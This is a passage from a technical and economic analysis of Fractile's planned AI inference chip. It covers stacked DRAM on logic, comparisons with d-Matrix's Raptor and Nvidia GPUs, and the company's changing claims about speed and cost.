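The bandwidth rule limits the number of steps per second, but one step can yield several tokens. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, much as it processes a prompt. Suppose the small model proposes "either party may cancel" where the large model would have produced "either party may terminate", and count each word as a token. The system keeps the first three words and replaces the fourth, so it produces four tokens while reading the large model's weights only once.

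DeepSeek-V3 has a lightweight module that makes such guesses, and Zhao and colleagues report that it makes generation 1.8 times as fast. With the same gain, the illustrative 50-billion-weight model would need only 667 steps to produce 1,200 tokens each second. The bandwidth needed for its weights would fall from 60 to 33 TB/s, and the time available for each layer would rise from 14 to 25 microseconds.

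*RPU* (2026), which proposes another high-bandwidth inference chip, notes that speculative decoding is effective only in small batches. Checking the guessed tokens adds almost no time when the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle, but a large batch already keeps them busier. Fractile's chip could also use the technique, so the technique wouldn't necessarily narrow the gap with GPUs. But it does raise Goodwin's baseline of 40 tokens per second, and so does better scheduling. Shan and colleagues found that TileRT, software that runs the whole model as one continuous program, made existing GPUs two to three times faster for a single user.

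### Time spent on tools

*Fractile: The future of AI inference* (Accel, 2026) describes the applications Accel has in mind as models that reason, search, code, test and iterate. Accel co-led Fractile's funding round in May. A faster inference chip does not shorten the time an agent spends waiting for a search or a software test.

If an agent's job takes 30 days, with a fifth of that time spent on tools and the rest on decoding, then decoding takes 24 days. A chip that decodes 30 times faster cuts this to 0.8 days. The tools still take six days, so the job takes 6.8 days and is only 4.4 times faster. Even if decoding took no time, the job would be only five times faster. For this chip to make the job ten times faster, tools would have to take less than 7% of the original time.

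That share will vary a lot. A mathematical proof might need few tools, whereas a drug project may have to wait for laboratory experiments. Operators can speed up some tools, for example by running software tests in parallel. While an agent waits, its cache either keeps occupying memory or has to move to slower storage and back.

### A millionfold and 40-fold

By Goodwin's figures, chip speed has grown a millionfold over the past 25 years and memory bandwidth 40-fold, which gives the 25,000-fold gap that Stanciuc describes.

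The millionfold figure agrees well with published data. Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Memory Wall*, fitted trends to 20 years of server hardware data and found that peak arithmetic speed tripled every two years, which would be a 920,000-fold increase over 25 years. But they also found that DRAM bandwidth grew by a factor of only 1.6 every two years, or about 360-fold over 25 years. The gap would then be about 2,600-fold, a tenth of the one Stanciuc describes. A Stanford course website, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, puts the growth of memory bandwidth at 28% a year, or about 480-fold over 25 years. Goodwin's 40-fold figure implies growth of only 16% a year.

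He may have been counting something narrower, such as the bandwidth of links between chips. Gholami and colleagues found that this grew 1.4 times every two years, or 67-fold over 25 years, which is closer to his figure. Or he may have meant the speed of a single memory connection. In Ma and Patterson's data, the maximum bandwidth of an HBM stack rose 16-fold between 2013 and 2026, but each pin became only eight times faster, and the rest came from doubling the number of pins. GPUs have also gained bandwidth by using more stacks.

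The "gap" of 25,000 compares two rates of growth. The number of operations a chip can do in the time it takes to fetch a byte is much smaller, about 208 for Rubin at 16-bit precision. Arithmetic and bandwidth have also diverged less lately. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* reports that arithmetic speed rose about sevenfold from Nvidia's A100 to its B200, while HBM bandwidth rose about fourfold. Memory capacity has fallen further behind. *FengHuang* (2025), a paper on memory systems for inference, finds that arithmetic speed per gigabyte of GPU memory rose about 34-fold from the V100 to the GB200. Goodwin is right that memory has lagged, but his 40-fold figure probably overstates by how much. This doesn't change the bandwidth Fractile needs, which depends on the model, the context and the speed wanted.

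## What research papers and test chips show about stacking memory on logic

The 50-billion-weight model in the earlier example needs 60 TB/s of memory bandwidth, about three times what a Rubin GPU gets from HBM, to serve one user at 1,200 tokens per second. Fractile hopes to get its bandwidth by putting DRAM directly on top of the logic. Several research groups have simulated such chips, and a few companies have built test silicon, so there is public evidence on what the technique can deliver and what makes it difficult.

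### Joining DRAM to logic

Factories make DRAM and logic by different processes on separate wafers. To stack them, a manufacturer can bond whole wafers and then cut them into dies, or cut the wafers first and bond the individual dies. The simplest arrangement is face to face, with the circuit sides of the DRAM and logic against each other.

Tiny solder bumps are the older way to connect the two faces. Hybrid bonding uses copper pads set in a flat layer of insulator. The manufacturer presses the faces together so that the insulators stick, then heats them until the pads expand and fuse. Pads can sit much closer together than bumps. *Hardware-Software Co-design for 3D-DRAM-based LLM Serving Accelerator* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives a pitch (the distance between the centres of neighbouring pads) of 3 micrometres, which fits 110,000 connections into a square millimetre. The Taiwanese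 chipmaker TSMC is at 6 micrometres, according to Tom's Hardware's *The current state of Hybrid Bonding in 2026* (2026), which would allow about 28,000. The 36-micrometre pitch that d-Matrix uses allows about 770.

A stack with several DRAM layers also needs through-silicon vias (TSVs), copper-filled holes that carry signals and power through one die to the next. Li and colleagues' industrial partners consider four DRAM layers the limit of the mature process.

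### Many slow connections instead of a few fast ones

An HBM stack also has vertical connections inside it, but it sits beside the processor, so all its data has to cross the processor's edge. ServeTheHome's *d-Matrix Raptor 3D-DRAM Accelerator for Generative Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports d-Matrix's estimate that a package has room for 8 to 16 stacks, which limits HBM4 to about 20 TB/s. Rubin, at 19.2 TB/s, is close to that limit. DRAM on top of the logic can use the chip's whole face, which quadruples in area when the chip's width and height double, while the length of its edge only doubles.

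Stacking memory on logic allows so many connections that none of them has to be fast. Under the industry standard, an HBM4 stack has 2,048 data connections, each carrying up to 8 gigabits per second, for a total of about 2 TB/s. *A Full-Stack Performance Evaluation Infrastructure for 3D-DRAM-based LLM Accelerators* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes a test chip with 262,144 connections, each carrying only 0.5 gigabits per second, for a total of 16 TB/s, about eight times as much as one HBM4 stack.

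The chip covers 800 square millimetres, so it has about 330 data connections per square millimetre. A 3-micrometre pitch would allow over 300 times as many. Even bumps at a 36-micrometre pitch would fit all 330, with room left for power connections. The bonding pitch therefore probably doesn't limit bandwidth in these designs. The number of DRAM banks (independent blocks of memory cells) that the chip can read at once and the speed of each bank matter more.

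Short connections also save energy, because a chip has to charge and discharge a wire to send a signal, and a longer wire takes more charge. In slides for a memory panel at Stanford (2026), Ralph Wittig of AMD put the energy to move one bit at about 12 picojoules for memory on a circuit board, 3.5 for HBM and 0.2 for hybrid-bonded DRAM. Other figures for stacked DRAM are higher. The two papers just mentioned, both from a Peking University group, use 0.66 picojoules or slightly more. The 0.66 figure comes from a 2023 test chip, which *LaMoSys3.5D* (2025) also cites. In the Stanford slides, d-Matrix reports 0.35 picojoules for its own test chip. These figures aren't fully comparable, because d-Matrix seems to count only the link between the dies, while the Peking University group counts the whole memory access.

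All of these energy figures are still well below HBM's. Moving data at 60 TB/s would take about 1,700 watts with HBM at 3.5 picojoules per bit, and about 320 watts with stacked DRAM at 0.66 picojoules per bit.

### What the simulations found

The first Peking University paper, from March 2026, presents Helios, a design that exists only in simulation. Helios stacks four layers of DRAM, totalling 80 GB, on a 12-nanometre logic die. It handles only decode and leaves prefill to GPUs. Across five language models, Helios decoded 3.25 times as fast on average as the best alternative for each model. The alternatives were Nvidia's A100 GPU and versions of the A100 with arithmetic units built into the HBM. But the A100 dates from 2020 and has about a tenth of Rubin's memory bandwidth, so this result is weak evidence of how Helios would compare with current hardware.

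The second paper, from April, is stronger evidence because the group checked its simulator, ATLAS, against the 16 TB/s test chip, which has a 7-nanometre logic die under four layers of DRAM. Simulated times for complete inference runs were within 6.4% of measured times. In the simulator, the best stacked designs ran up to 3.64 times as fast as GPUs. The data-centre comparison used Nvidia's H200, which has 4.8 TB/s of memory bandwidth. The stacked chip had 3.3 times as much, which accounts for most of the gain.

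Rubin's 19.2 TB/s is more than the stacked chip's 16 TB/s. Rubin combines two large dies, so a fairer comparison might be with two stacked chips, which would have 32 TB/s, still less than twice Rubin's bandwidth. Li and colleagues also tested ATLAS only on contexts of 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, well short of the long jobs Fractile is targeting. The simulator predicts only speed and temperature, not whether a factory could make such chips at a reasonable price.

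*DeepStack* compares clusters of stacked chips, each with 13.1 TB/s of memory bandwidth, against clusters of H100s and H200s adjusted to the same 7-nanometre process, with total silicon area held equal. The stacked systems decoded up to 2.79 times as fast, but only 1.30 to 1.48 times as fast with 1,024 requests in a batch, which fits the earlier arithmetic on batching. The prompts and answers were only 1,024 tokens each. Longer contexts, where batching helps less, would probably favour stacked memory more.

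A stacked chip may also fail to reach its rated bandwidth. A DRAM bank copies one row of cells at a time into a buffer and reads from there. To read a different row, it has to close the current row and open the new one, and it delivers no data while it does so. In HBM, several banks share each set of wires, so another bank can send data in the meantime. In a stacked chip, each bank may have its own wires, which sit idle whenever that bank changes rows.

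Liu, Crawford and colleagues (2026) simulated this effect in *Exploring the Efficiency of 3D-Stacked AI Chip Architecture for LLM Inference*. When they spread the model's data evenly over the banks, decode stopped getting faster at a bandwidth of about 10 TB/s. At 16 TB/s, row changes took up 43% of the decode time. They cut the loss to 15% or less by using different banks for data that the chip needs at the same moment. A compiler would have to do this placement, so a stacked chip's speed depends heavily on its software. Liu and colleagues compared stacked designs with each other rather than with GPUs. They found no commercial 3D AI chip to test their simulator on, so they used a Graphcore processor with some of its SRAM standing in for DRAM.

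Their default design also devotes 433 of the logic die's roughly 800 square millimetres to SRAM, which holds data on its way from the DRAM to the arithmetic units. The logic die of a chip that keeps its weights in DRAM may therefore still be more than half SRAM by area.

### d-Matrix's Raptor

d-Matrix's Raptor is probably the closest public counterpart to Fractile's chip. Knight (2026) reports in *Raptor chip stacks 3D DRAM to tackle inference memory limits* that d-Matrix first tries each risky technology on a test chip. For stacked DRAM, that chip was Pavehawk, which has a 5-nanometre TSMC logic die on top of a DRAM die and reached d-Matrix's laboratory in August 2025. *Going Vertical* (d-Matrix, 2026) reports that Pavehawk met its performance and power targets, using about 0.4 picojoules per bit in the worst cases across a range of voltages and temperatures. d-Matrix made these measurements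 itself, and they cover the memory link, not the speed of a language model.

d-Matrix's Raptor has a 4-nanometre logic die above the DRAM, about 100 TB/s of bandwidth and 32 GB of memory per card. The 32 GB version that d-Matrix presented at the Hot Chips conference has one layer of DRAM, though HotHardware mentions up to four. In November 2026, d-Matrix said Raptor would come out in 2027.

d-Matrix projects that a rack of 72 cards will serve a model of about three trillion weights, with a million tokens of context, at roughly 1,000 tokens per second per user. The memory bandwidth would be sufficient. The rack holds 2.3 TB, and the weights take up 1.5 TB of that at four bits each. Reading the entire memory at every step would take a third of a millisecond, which allows about 3,100 steps per second. Passing messages among the 72 cards is more likely to limit the speed. HotHardware also lists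 projections of 785 tokens per second per user for Kimi K3 and 2,121 for the smaller GLM 5.2, both with 32 users, and notes that d-Matrix has yet to give a live demonstration.

d-Matrix's comparisons with HBM need some care. Its claim of ten times the bandwidth of HBM4 compares one stack with another. Its claim of about 20 times compares bandwidth per square millimetre of silicon, 32.6 GB/s against 1.5. A whole Raptor card appears to have about five times the bandwidth of a Rubin GPU, and it has a ninth of the memory. On energy, d-Matrix claims a 13.5-fold saving, which works out as 0.37 picojoules per bit against 5. But elsewhere in the same talk it put HBM at 2.4 picojoules, and on that figure the saving is 6.5-fold.

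### How widely the designs differ

| Design | Status | DRAM layers | Memory | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helios | Simulated | 4 | 80 GB | 16 TB/s |
| Chip used to check ATLAS | Test chip | 4 | 80 GB | 16 TB/s |
| Stacked chip in *DeepStack* | Modelled | 4 | 69 GB | 13 TB/s |
| Default design of Liu and colleagues | Simulated | 8 | 192 GB | 12 TB/s |
| Raptor card | Due in 2027 | 1 | 32 GB | about 100 TB/s |

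All five designs stack DRAM and logic, but their bandwidth varies eightfold and their capacity sixfold. An operator would need at least four chips like the one behind ATLAS to run the 50-billion-weight model at 1,200 tokens per second. One Raptor card has enough bandwidth but can't hold all the weights, so the operator would need two.

This evidence supports Fractile's general approach. Stacked DRAM has worked in fabricated chips, and it can deliver more bandwidth per square millimetre and per watt than HBM. But a buyer can't infer from Fractile's use of stacked DRAM whether its chip will have less bandwidth than Rubin or several times as much. Other companies' test chips also can't show that Fractile's stack works, since it may use a different DRAM die, bonding method and layout.

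### Heat

DRAM stores each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away, so the chip has to keep rewriting, or "refreshing", its contents. A memory bank can't deliver data while it is refreshing. The charge leaks faster when the chip is hot. By d-Matrix's figures, its DRAM retains data for 32 milliseconds at 85°C but only 4 milliseconds at 105°C, so it needs refreshing eight times as often at the higher temperature.

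The order of the layers matters because the cooler normally sits on top of the package. If the DRAM is above the logic, as one of Fractile's investors has described the company's chip, the logic's heat has to pass through the memory to reach the cooler. d-Matrix puts the logic on top for this reason.

Designers can also limit the power. d-Matrix sets a ceiling of 0.5 watts per square millimetre for a liquid-cooled stack with one layer of DRAM. Liu and colleagues use a ceiling of 0.7, which would allow an 800-square-millimetre chip to draw 560 watts. Helios stayed below 75°C in simulation, but only with advanced liquid cooling.

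Adding layers raises a stack's temperature less than adding power does. In the thermal model that *DeepStack* uses, a four-layer stack running at 100 watts is 60°C hotter than its surroundings, and doubling the layers to eight adds only 4°C. Many of the high-bandwidth designs in that study exceeded 85°C during sustained decoding.

Extra bandwidth can make a chip slower. When Li and colleagues doubled the number of memory channels in Helios, the DRAM drew so much more power that they had to reduce arithmetic throughput to stay within the temperature limit. Decode performance fell by about 7% on average, although small batches still gained. A company that advertises very high bandwidth may therefore have given up some arithmetic throughput, which would slow large batches the most.

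d-Matrix has also designed Raptor to tolerate heat. It expects the chip to run at up to 105°C, and has arranged the data so that the extra refreshing should cost less than 1.4% of the bandwidth.

### Power delivery

Putting the logic on top makes it harder to supply with power. A chip that uses 400 watts at 0.8 volts needs 500 amps, and in a design like Raptor's this current has to come up through the DRAM die. The TSVs have some resistance, so the voltage drops on the way. With the logic at the bottom, only the DRAM's current, which is smaller, has to pass through another die. So Fractile's arrangement is probably easier to power and harder to cool than d-Matrix's.

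Reducing the power used to move data helps with both problems. At 100 TB/s and 0.37 picojoules per bit, Raptor's memory link alone would use 296 watts. Wires use energy mainly when they switch between 0 and 1, so d-Matrix's circuits compare each block of data with the one before and flip all its bits if fewer wires would then switch. An extra bit records the flip. The company expects this to save 20%, or about 59 watts. *DeepStack* mentions another option, backside power delivery, which runs the power wiring along the rear of the die.

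### Yield

Every die in a stack has to work. A manufacturer that bonds whole wafers can't leave out the bad dies, because each die is bonded to whichever one sits opposite it on the other wafer. If 90% of the dies on every wafer are good and the faults are random, 81% of stacks with one layer of DRAM will work, but only 59% of stacks with four. Bonding dies that have already passed their tests avoids much of this loss, but the factory then has to align and bond them one at a time. Fractile's search for a yield engineer with wafer-stacking experience suggests that it may bond whole wafers and face the larger loss.

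Spare memory banks can make many imperfect stacks usable. Raptor's DRAM die has 840 banks. If 1% were faulty, each die would have about eight bad banks, and a channel with a missing bank could slow down everything that depends on it. d-Matrix uses 768 of the banks and keeps 72 as spares. Switches let a channel with a faulty bank use its neighbour's instead. The neighbour then takes a bank from the next channel, and so on until a channel takes a spare.

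d-Matrix also chose its coarse 36-micrometre pitch because the process is cheap, proven and high-yielding. Finer bonding is less settled for tall stacks. SK hynix, a leading HBM maker, is keeping its existing solder-based method for the generation that goes into Rubin and leaving hybrid bonding for HBM5, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix pushes hybrid bonding HBM5 as AI memory hits 775-micron ceiling* (2026).

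### Capacity

The trillion-weight model from the earlier example, which fits on four Rubin GPUs, would need 13 chips with 80 GB each, or 32 Raptor cards, before counting KV caches. In d-Matrix's example, the caches for 64 users with a million tokens of context each need 935 GB, which would take another 30 cards.

More DRAM layers would help. Wang (2026), in *Taiwan joins post-HBM memory race with Intel, SoftBank*, reports that Intel, SoftBank's subsidiary SAIMEMORY and the Taiwanese companies Powerchip (PSMC) and AP Memory have demonstrated nine-layer DRAM. But in *DeepStack*'s model, usable bandwidth starts to fall beyond ten layers, because the logic die runs out of room for the SRAM needed to buffer incoming data.

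Using more chips solves the capacity problem but requires more communication between them. In simulations of Helios with eight devices, messages between devices took 28% of the decode time on average and 53% in the worst case. d-Matrix saves space by storing weights in four bits and caches in eight, which GPUs can also do.

### Memory made to order

HBM is a standard part that chip designers can buy from more than one maker. DRAM stacked with logic has to fit the logic above or below it, with its connections in the right places and its banks arranged to suit the arithmetic units.

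Raptor's memory reads don't match the block size of its arithmetic units, which take data in blocks of 128 bytes. Each channel has three banks that deliver 32 bytes each, so one read gives only 96 bytes. Using two reads for each block would waste a third of the 192 bytes delivered, or about 33 TB/s across the chip. d-Matrix solved this by grouping the data so that four reads fill exactly three blocks. Helios instead fits memory to logic with an extra die between the two, which gathers the connections from many DRAM banks and brings them down in convenient places. This gives the logic designers more freedom but adds another die to make and bond.

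The commercial problem may be harder than the technical one. At the Stanford panel, Hoshik Kim of SK hynix listed custom versus standard memory among the under-appreciated challenges of new memory, along with a "chicken-and-egg problem". Presumably memory makers want customers before they invest in a new product, and chip designers want to see the product before they commit to it. If a custom DRAM supplier is late, its customer can't simply switch suppliers.

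PieceMakers, a Taiwanese DRAM designer, specialises in custom memory stacks that are hybrid-bonded directly onto a processor. It expects to ship stacked DRAM in 2027 and relies on design fees until then, according to *Piecemakers bets edge AI devices will diverge from reliance on HBM* (Downing, 2026). Its main partner, the memory maker Nanya, agreed to pay up to NT$660 million for about 38% of the company, according to *Nanya Technology Partners With PieceMakers to Develop Customized Ultra-High-Bandwidth Memory* (Nomad76). PieceMakers joined Taiwan's Emerging Stock Board in September 2026. Another company, PSMC, bonds DRAM wafers to logic wafers. It expects new design software to shorten the work of combining them by one to two months, according to Synopsys' *Upgrading 3DIC Packaging for Faster AI Inference with PSMC*.

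The larger memory makers are at an earlier stage. In July 2026, SK hynix was hiring its first engineers dedicated to 3D-stacked DRAM and had reportedly found a customer, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Hires for 3D-Stacked DRAM-on-Logic With a U.S. Customer* (2026). Micron is also developing memory that sits directly on processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron plans to use wafer bonding and High-NA EUV for next-gen DRAM*. TrendForce reports that Intel and SAIMEMORY plan to finish a prototype of their stacked memory by 2027 and aim for mass production in 2029.

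PieceMakers, SK hynix and Micron are aiming this kind of memory at phones and other devices outside the data centre, which run much smaller models. A data-centre chip like Fractile's needs far more capacity and produces far more heat, so a supplier's success with small devices wouldn't show that it could supply Fractile. PieceMakers' 2027 date matches Fractile's, but Fractile has not said who makes its DRAM.

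## How the claimed speed and cost compare with measured hardware

Fractile has given at least four different figures for its advantage over existing hardware. Its launch press release, which Semiconductor Digest carried in July 2024, set "initial targets" of 100 times faster and 10 times cheaper. By May 2026 the company was claiming up to 25 times the speed at a tenth of the cost in its public materials, according to Converge Digest's *Fractile Raises $220M to Accelerate AI Inference Hardware*. In November Goodwin claimed up to 10 times faster. The older figures still circulate. DIGIT, a technology news site, repeated the hundredfold claim when Fractile announced its UK expansion in February 2026, and Hart (2026), in *Fractile's $720M Series C Funds UK AI Chip for 2027 Launch*, still gave 25 times the day after Goodwin's claim appeared.

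| Date | Claim | Speaker | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 100 times faster, 10 times cheaper | Fractile and Goodwin | "Nvidia's GPUs" (Kahn); H100 (XPU.pub) |
| February 2026 | 100 times faster, a tenth of the cost | Fractile, via DIGIT | Nvidia's GPUs, none named |
| May 2026 | Up to 25 times faster, a tenth of the cost | Fractile, via Converge Digest | "Existing hardware" |
| May 2026 | From 40 to 1,200 tokens per second (30 times) | Goodwin for the 40, via Tech.eu; Senkut for the 1,200 | "Existing chips", none named |
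| November 2026 | Up to 10 times faster | Goodwin, via Stanciuc | None given |

Only one of these baselines is a specific GPU, the H100 of 2022, and none specifies an AI model. In February 2026 SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia's newer GB300 NVL72 rack reached up to 65 times the performance of a well-tuned H100 system at the same precision, and up to 100 times when the rack used 4-bit numbers and the H100 system used 8-bit numbers. If Fractile's 2024 claim was about total output compared with an H100, Nvidia has already matched it in the most favourable cases.

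The claimed speedup may have dropped from 100 times to 10 because Fractile now compares its chip with faster hardware. A chip 100 times as fast as an H100 might be only a few times as fast as the best machine of 2026. But Fractile may also have lowered its expectations, particularly if it changed the chip's main memory. Outsiders can't tell whether it did without figures that use the same baseline.

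In May 2026 The Next Web reported that Fractile had supported its claims only with simulations and results from "small silicon", presumably test chips that contain part of the design. Tests on such chips can confirm the speed of a circuit or a memory link, but not the speed of a large model on a full system. The 1,200 tokens per second is a target, which Senkut says Fractile needs to achieve "at scale" and Sacra calls a goal. w.media's *Fractile raises US$ 220 million for AI inference hardware* gives a similar target of more than 1,000 for large-context workloads.

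### What GPUs already do

Goodwin's baseline of 40 tokens per second is realistic for ordinary service. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, which estimates how much demand the world's Blackwell GPUs could serve, assumes that users expect at least 35. Operators choose speeds like these because they are cheap to provide, but the same GPUs can run much faster. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) describes 150 tokens per second as about 50% faster than the "fast modes" that AI companies sell for their leading models, so those modes run at roughly 100.

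SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX, an open-source benchmark that tests models on different hardware at a range of speeds. The table gives some of the fastest results for a single user. The first five rows are SemiAnalysis's own, and the last comes from CoreWeave, a cloud company that tested an early Vera Rubin rack with 72 Rubin GPUs.

| Hardware | Model | Input and output tokens | Tokens per second per user |
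|---|---|---|---|
| B300 GPUs | GLM-5, 8-bit | 8,000 and 1,000 | 114 |
| GB300 rack | GLM-5, 4-bit | 8,000 and 1,000 | 181 |
| Eight B200 GPUs with TileRT | GLM-5, 8-bit | 8,000 and 1,000 | 340 |
| Eight B200 GPUs with TileRT | GLM-5, 8-bit | 1,000 and 1,000 | 494 |
| GB300 rack | DeepSeek R1 | 8,000 and 1,000 | 300 |
| Vera Rubin rack | DeepSeek R1, 4-bit | 8,000 and 1,000 | at least 350 |

Software made a large difference in the B200 results. With TileRT, eight B200s were almost twice as fast for one user as a rack of newer GPUs running conventional software. Shan and colleagues calculate that GLM-5 reads 42 GB per token at 8 bits, so the server's 64 TB/s of memory bandwidth would allow about 1,520 tokens per second. TileRT reached between 22% and 32% of that, leaving most of the bandwidth unused. A chip with the same bandwidth but shorter delays could in principle be three times as fast.

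The version of TileRT that SemiAnalysis tested serves one request at a time on each server, and it supports only a few models because engineers have to prepare each one in advance. However, the Chinese companies Xiaomi and Z.ai already sell fast versions of their models that run on TileRT. The link to Xiaomi's announcement in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* ends in "1000tps", which suggests that Xiaomi advertises about 1,000 tokens per second.

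Larger models run more slowly. Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, ran at about 215 tokens per second per user on Blackwell GPUs in Nvidia's measurements, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Delivers Up to 30x Higher Agentic AI Throughput*.

Fractile's closest rivals on speed are SRAM-based machines, and most of the public evidence about them concerns their design. Cerebras makes a wafer-sized processor with 44 GB of SRAM and 21,000 TB/s of bandwidth, over 300 times that of eight B200s combined. Shan and colleagues write that it serves a dense model of 70 billion weights faster than any eight-GPU server could with any software. But storing GLM-5's 744 billion weights at one byte each would take 17 of these wafers. Nvidia pairs the Groq 3 LPX, a rack of its Groq 3 chips, with Vera Rubin. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that Nvidia rates the platform at 400 tokens per second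 per user on trillion-weight models, with contexts of up to 400,000 tokens, but this is a specification rather than a benchmark result.

### Speed for one user and output for everyone

Speed per user alone is a poor guide to cost, because smaller batches serve each user faster but reduce total output. In the configuration where Shan and colleagues found a 30-fold loss of output, each GPU produced about 5,900 tokens per second in total when each user received 25 per second, but only about 200 when each user received 260.

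If the GPU costs $2.36 an hour to own and run, which is SemiAnalysis's estimate for a GB300, a million tokens cost about 11 cents at 5,900 tokens per second and $3.28 at 200 tokens per second. The buyer pays about 30 times as much for tokens that arrive ten times as fast.

Customers pay more for faster inference. In February 2026 Anthropic began offering a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that ran 2.5 times as fast. For long inputs, the prices Willison lists come to $225 per million output tokens in fast mode, six times the $37.50 charged in normal mode.

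The curve has a different shape for each machine, so the ratio between two machines depends on the speed at which a company chooses to compare them. Ibarra and colleagues compared the output per megawatt of Vera Rubin and the GB300 on DeepSeek R1. Rubin produced about twice as much at speeds of up to 100 tokens per second per user, and about four times as much at 200. At 300 it produced 5.4 times as much, mainly because the GB300 was at the limit of its speed range. At 350 the GB300 could not serve the model at all.

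Other comparisons involving Rubin give larger numbers. CoreWeave reported that Rubin produced ten times the output per megawatt of a GB200, the GB300's predecessor, at about 150 tokens per second per user. Ibarra and colleagues point out that the GB200 results dated from 2025, before a year of software improvements. Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* gives up to 30 times the GB300's output per megawatt and up to 35 times lower token costs. For that test, Nvidia replayed recorded coding sessions with long contexts on a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. Rubin's lead over the GB300 therefore ranges from 2 to 30 times, depending on the workload and speed.

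Fractile's "up to 10 times faster" could come from a similarly favourable point. Any baseline also soon becomes outdated, because the software on existing machines keeps improving. SemiAnalysis recorded a hundredfold improvement on DeepSeek V4 in the 26 days after its release. Sacra's *Fractile's Race to Production* argues that such gains raise the standard a new chip must meet, because an operator that gets enough speed from its existing GPUs has less reason to buy other hardware.

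### 400, 1,000, 1,200 and 4,000 tokens per second

From Goodwin's baseline of 40 tokens per second, the claimed speedups would give 400 tokens per second at 10 times, 1,000 at 25 times, 1,200 at 30 times and 4,000 at 100 times.

GPUs already generate close to 400 tokens per second. TileRT exceeded that speed with short prompts and reached 340 with 8,000-token prompts. If Goodwin's latest claim means 400 tokens per second for one user, that speed would not be a great advance by 2027, though providing it cheaply to many users might be. If he means ten times the best result on a current GPU, the speed would be about 3,400 tokens per second, close to the 4,000 implied by the 2024 claim.

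The targets of 1,000 and 1,200 tokens per second are two to three and a half times the TileRT results. Those multiples are much smaller than 25 or 30, but the comparison is uneven because TileRT was serving one user with at most 8,000 tokens of input, whereas Fractile wants these speeds at long context and at a viable price. Reaching 1,200 with a full batch of long conversations would be a much bigger achievement than the ratio suggests. At 4,000 tokens per second, Fractile would be 8 to 12 times as fast as TileRT and well above any of the InferenceX results here.

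SemiAnalysis tested how long contexts affect GPUs by replaying an hour of its own Claude Code sessions on Kimi K3. The median turn had 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output, and the median session had 65 turns, according to the *InferenceX Articles*. A server with B300 GPUs had room for 3.25 million tokens of KV cache after loading the weights. Its total output grew with the number of simultaneous requests up to about eight. Beyond that, the server kept discarding caches it would soon need again. It reused stored results for less than 10% of the input, although 95% was possible in theory, and recomputed the rest.

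Fractile could show a very large advantage in a test like this if its machine had room for more conversations than the GPU server. With less room, its output would stop growing sooner as conversations were added, whatever its bandwidth. Fractile has not disclosed the machine's capacity, so it is unknown whether capacity would help or hurt its result.

The extra speed would save a month in Goodwin's 100-million-token example, but only minutes in everyday work like these sessions. A session with 65 turns of 444 tokens produces about 29,000 tokens, which take 12 minutes to generate at 40 tokens per second and 24 seconds at 1,200, not counting the time to read the inputs and run tools. That saving is still useful to a programmer who is waiting.

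### What "a tenth of the cost" could mean

The cost claim is ambiguous, and the ambiguity affects the comparison more than the choice of GPU does. If Fractile's chip is ten times faster and ten times cheaper than the GPU in the example above at its cheap setting of 25 tokens per second, it would deliver 250 tokens per second for about 1 cent per million tokens. The GPU costs $3.28 per million tokens at nearly that speed, so Fractile's chip would be about 300 times cheaper at equal speed. But if "a tenth of the cost" compares both machines at the high speed, Fractile's chip only has to reach about 33 cents per million tokens.

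The wording "up to 25x faster and at one-tenth the cost" also allows a weaker reading, in which the chip reaches its top speed with a few users and its lowest cost with many, but never both at once.

Under any of these readings, the cost of a token comes from the same few terms:

Cost per token = (hardware price ÷ lifetime in hours + power cost per hour + other costs per hour) ÷ (tokens per hour at full load × utilisation)

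Utilisation here is the share of time the machine spends on paying work. Ibarra and colleagues estimate the full cost of owning and running a Rubin GPU at $3.57 an hour. They don't break it down, so this split is only illustrative. If the GPU and its share of the rack cost $90,000 and last four years, the hardware costs $2.57 an hour. If the GPU needs 3 kilowatts, including cooling, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, power adds 30 cents. The remaining 70 cents would cover the building, staff and other costs.

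In CoreWeave's test, Rubin produced 96,446 tokens per second per megawatt while serving each user 300 tokens per second. That is about 289 tokens per second for each 3-kilowatt GPU. With the GPU busy 60% of the time, a million tokens cost $5.71.

| Change to one term | Cost per million tokens | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5.71 | – |
| Free electricity | $5.23 | 1.1 times |
| Utilisation of 90% | $3.81 | 1.5 times |
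| Half-price hardware, or twice the lifetime | $3.65 | 1.6 times |
| Free hardware | $1.60 | 3.6 times |
| Ten times the output | $0.57 | 10 times |

Even free hardware would not make tokens ten times cheaper, because the other running costs would remain. Most of a tenfold saving has to come from higher total output at the same speed per user. If Fractile's hardware cost half as much as Rubin's for the same power, it would still need 6.4 times Rubin's output to make tokens ten times cheaper.

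Fractile's cost claim may be achievable at high speeds per user. At 300 tokens per second per user, Rubin's output works out to only about one user per GPU, which leaves a lot of room for improvement. Stacked memory could provide some of that improvement, as d-Matrix expects its Raptor card to have about five times Rubin's bandwidth. Shorter software delays could add to the gain. The claim would be much harder to meet for cheap bulk work at 25 tokens per second per user, where batching already lets the GPU in Shan and colleagues' example produce thousands of tokens per second in total.

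Fractile's systems could also spend more time idle than GPUs. Shan and colleagues argue that an operator can move GPUs between prefill, ordinary decode and fast decode from hour to hour, while specialised machines can do only the job they were bought for. If demand for fast tokens is lower than expected, those machines sit idle. A Fractile system that was busy 30% of the time would need to produce twice as much while running to match the total output of a GPU that was busy 60% of the time. Specialised machines may also have shorter useful lives if new models stop suiting the hardware.

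The price Fractile charges depends on more than what the chip costs to make. Fractile could accept a lower profit margin than Nvidia, but it will spread its design costs over far fewer chips.

### The energy claim

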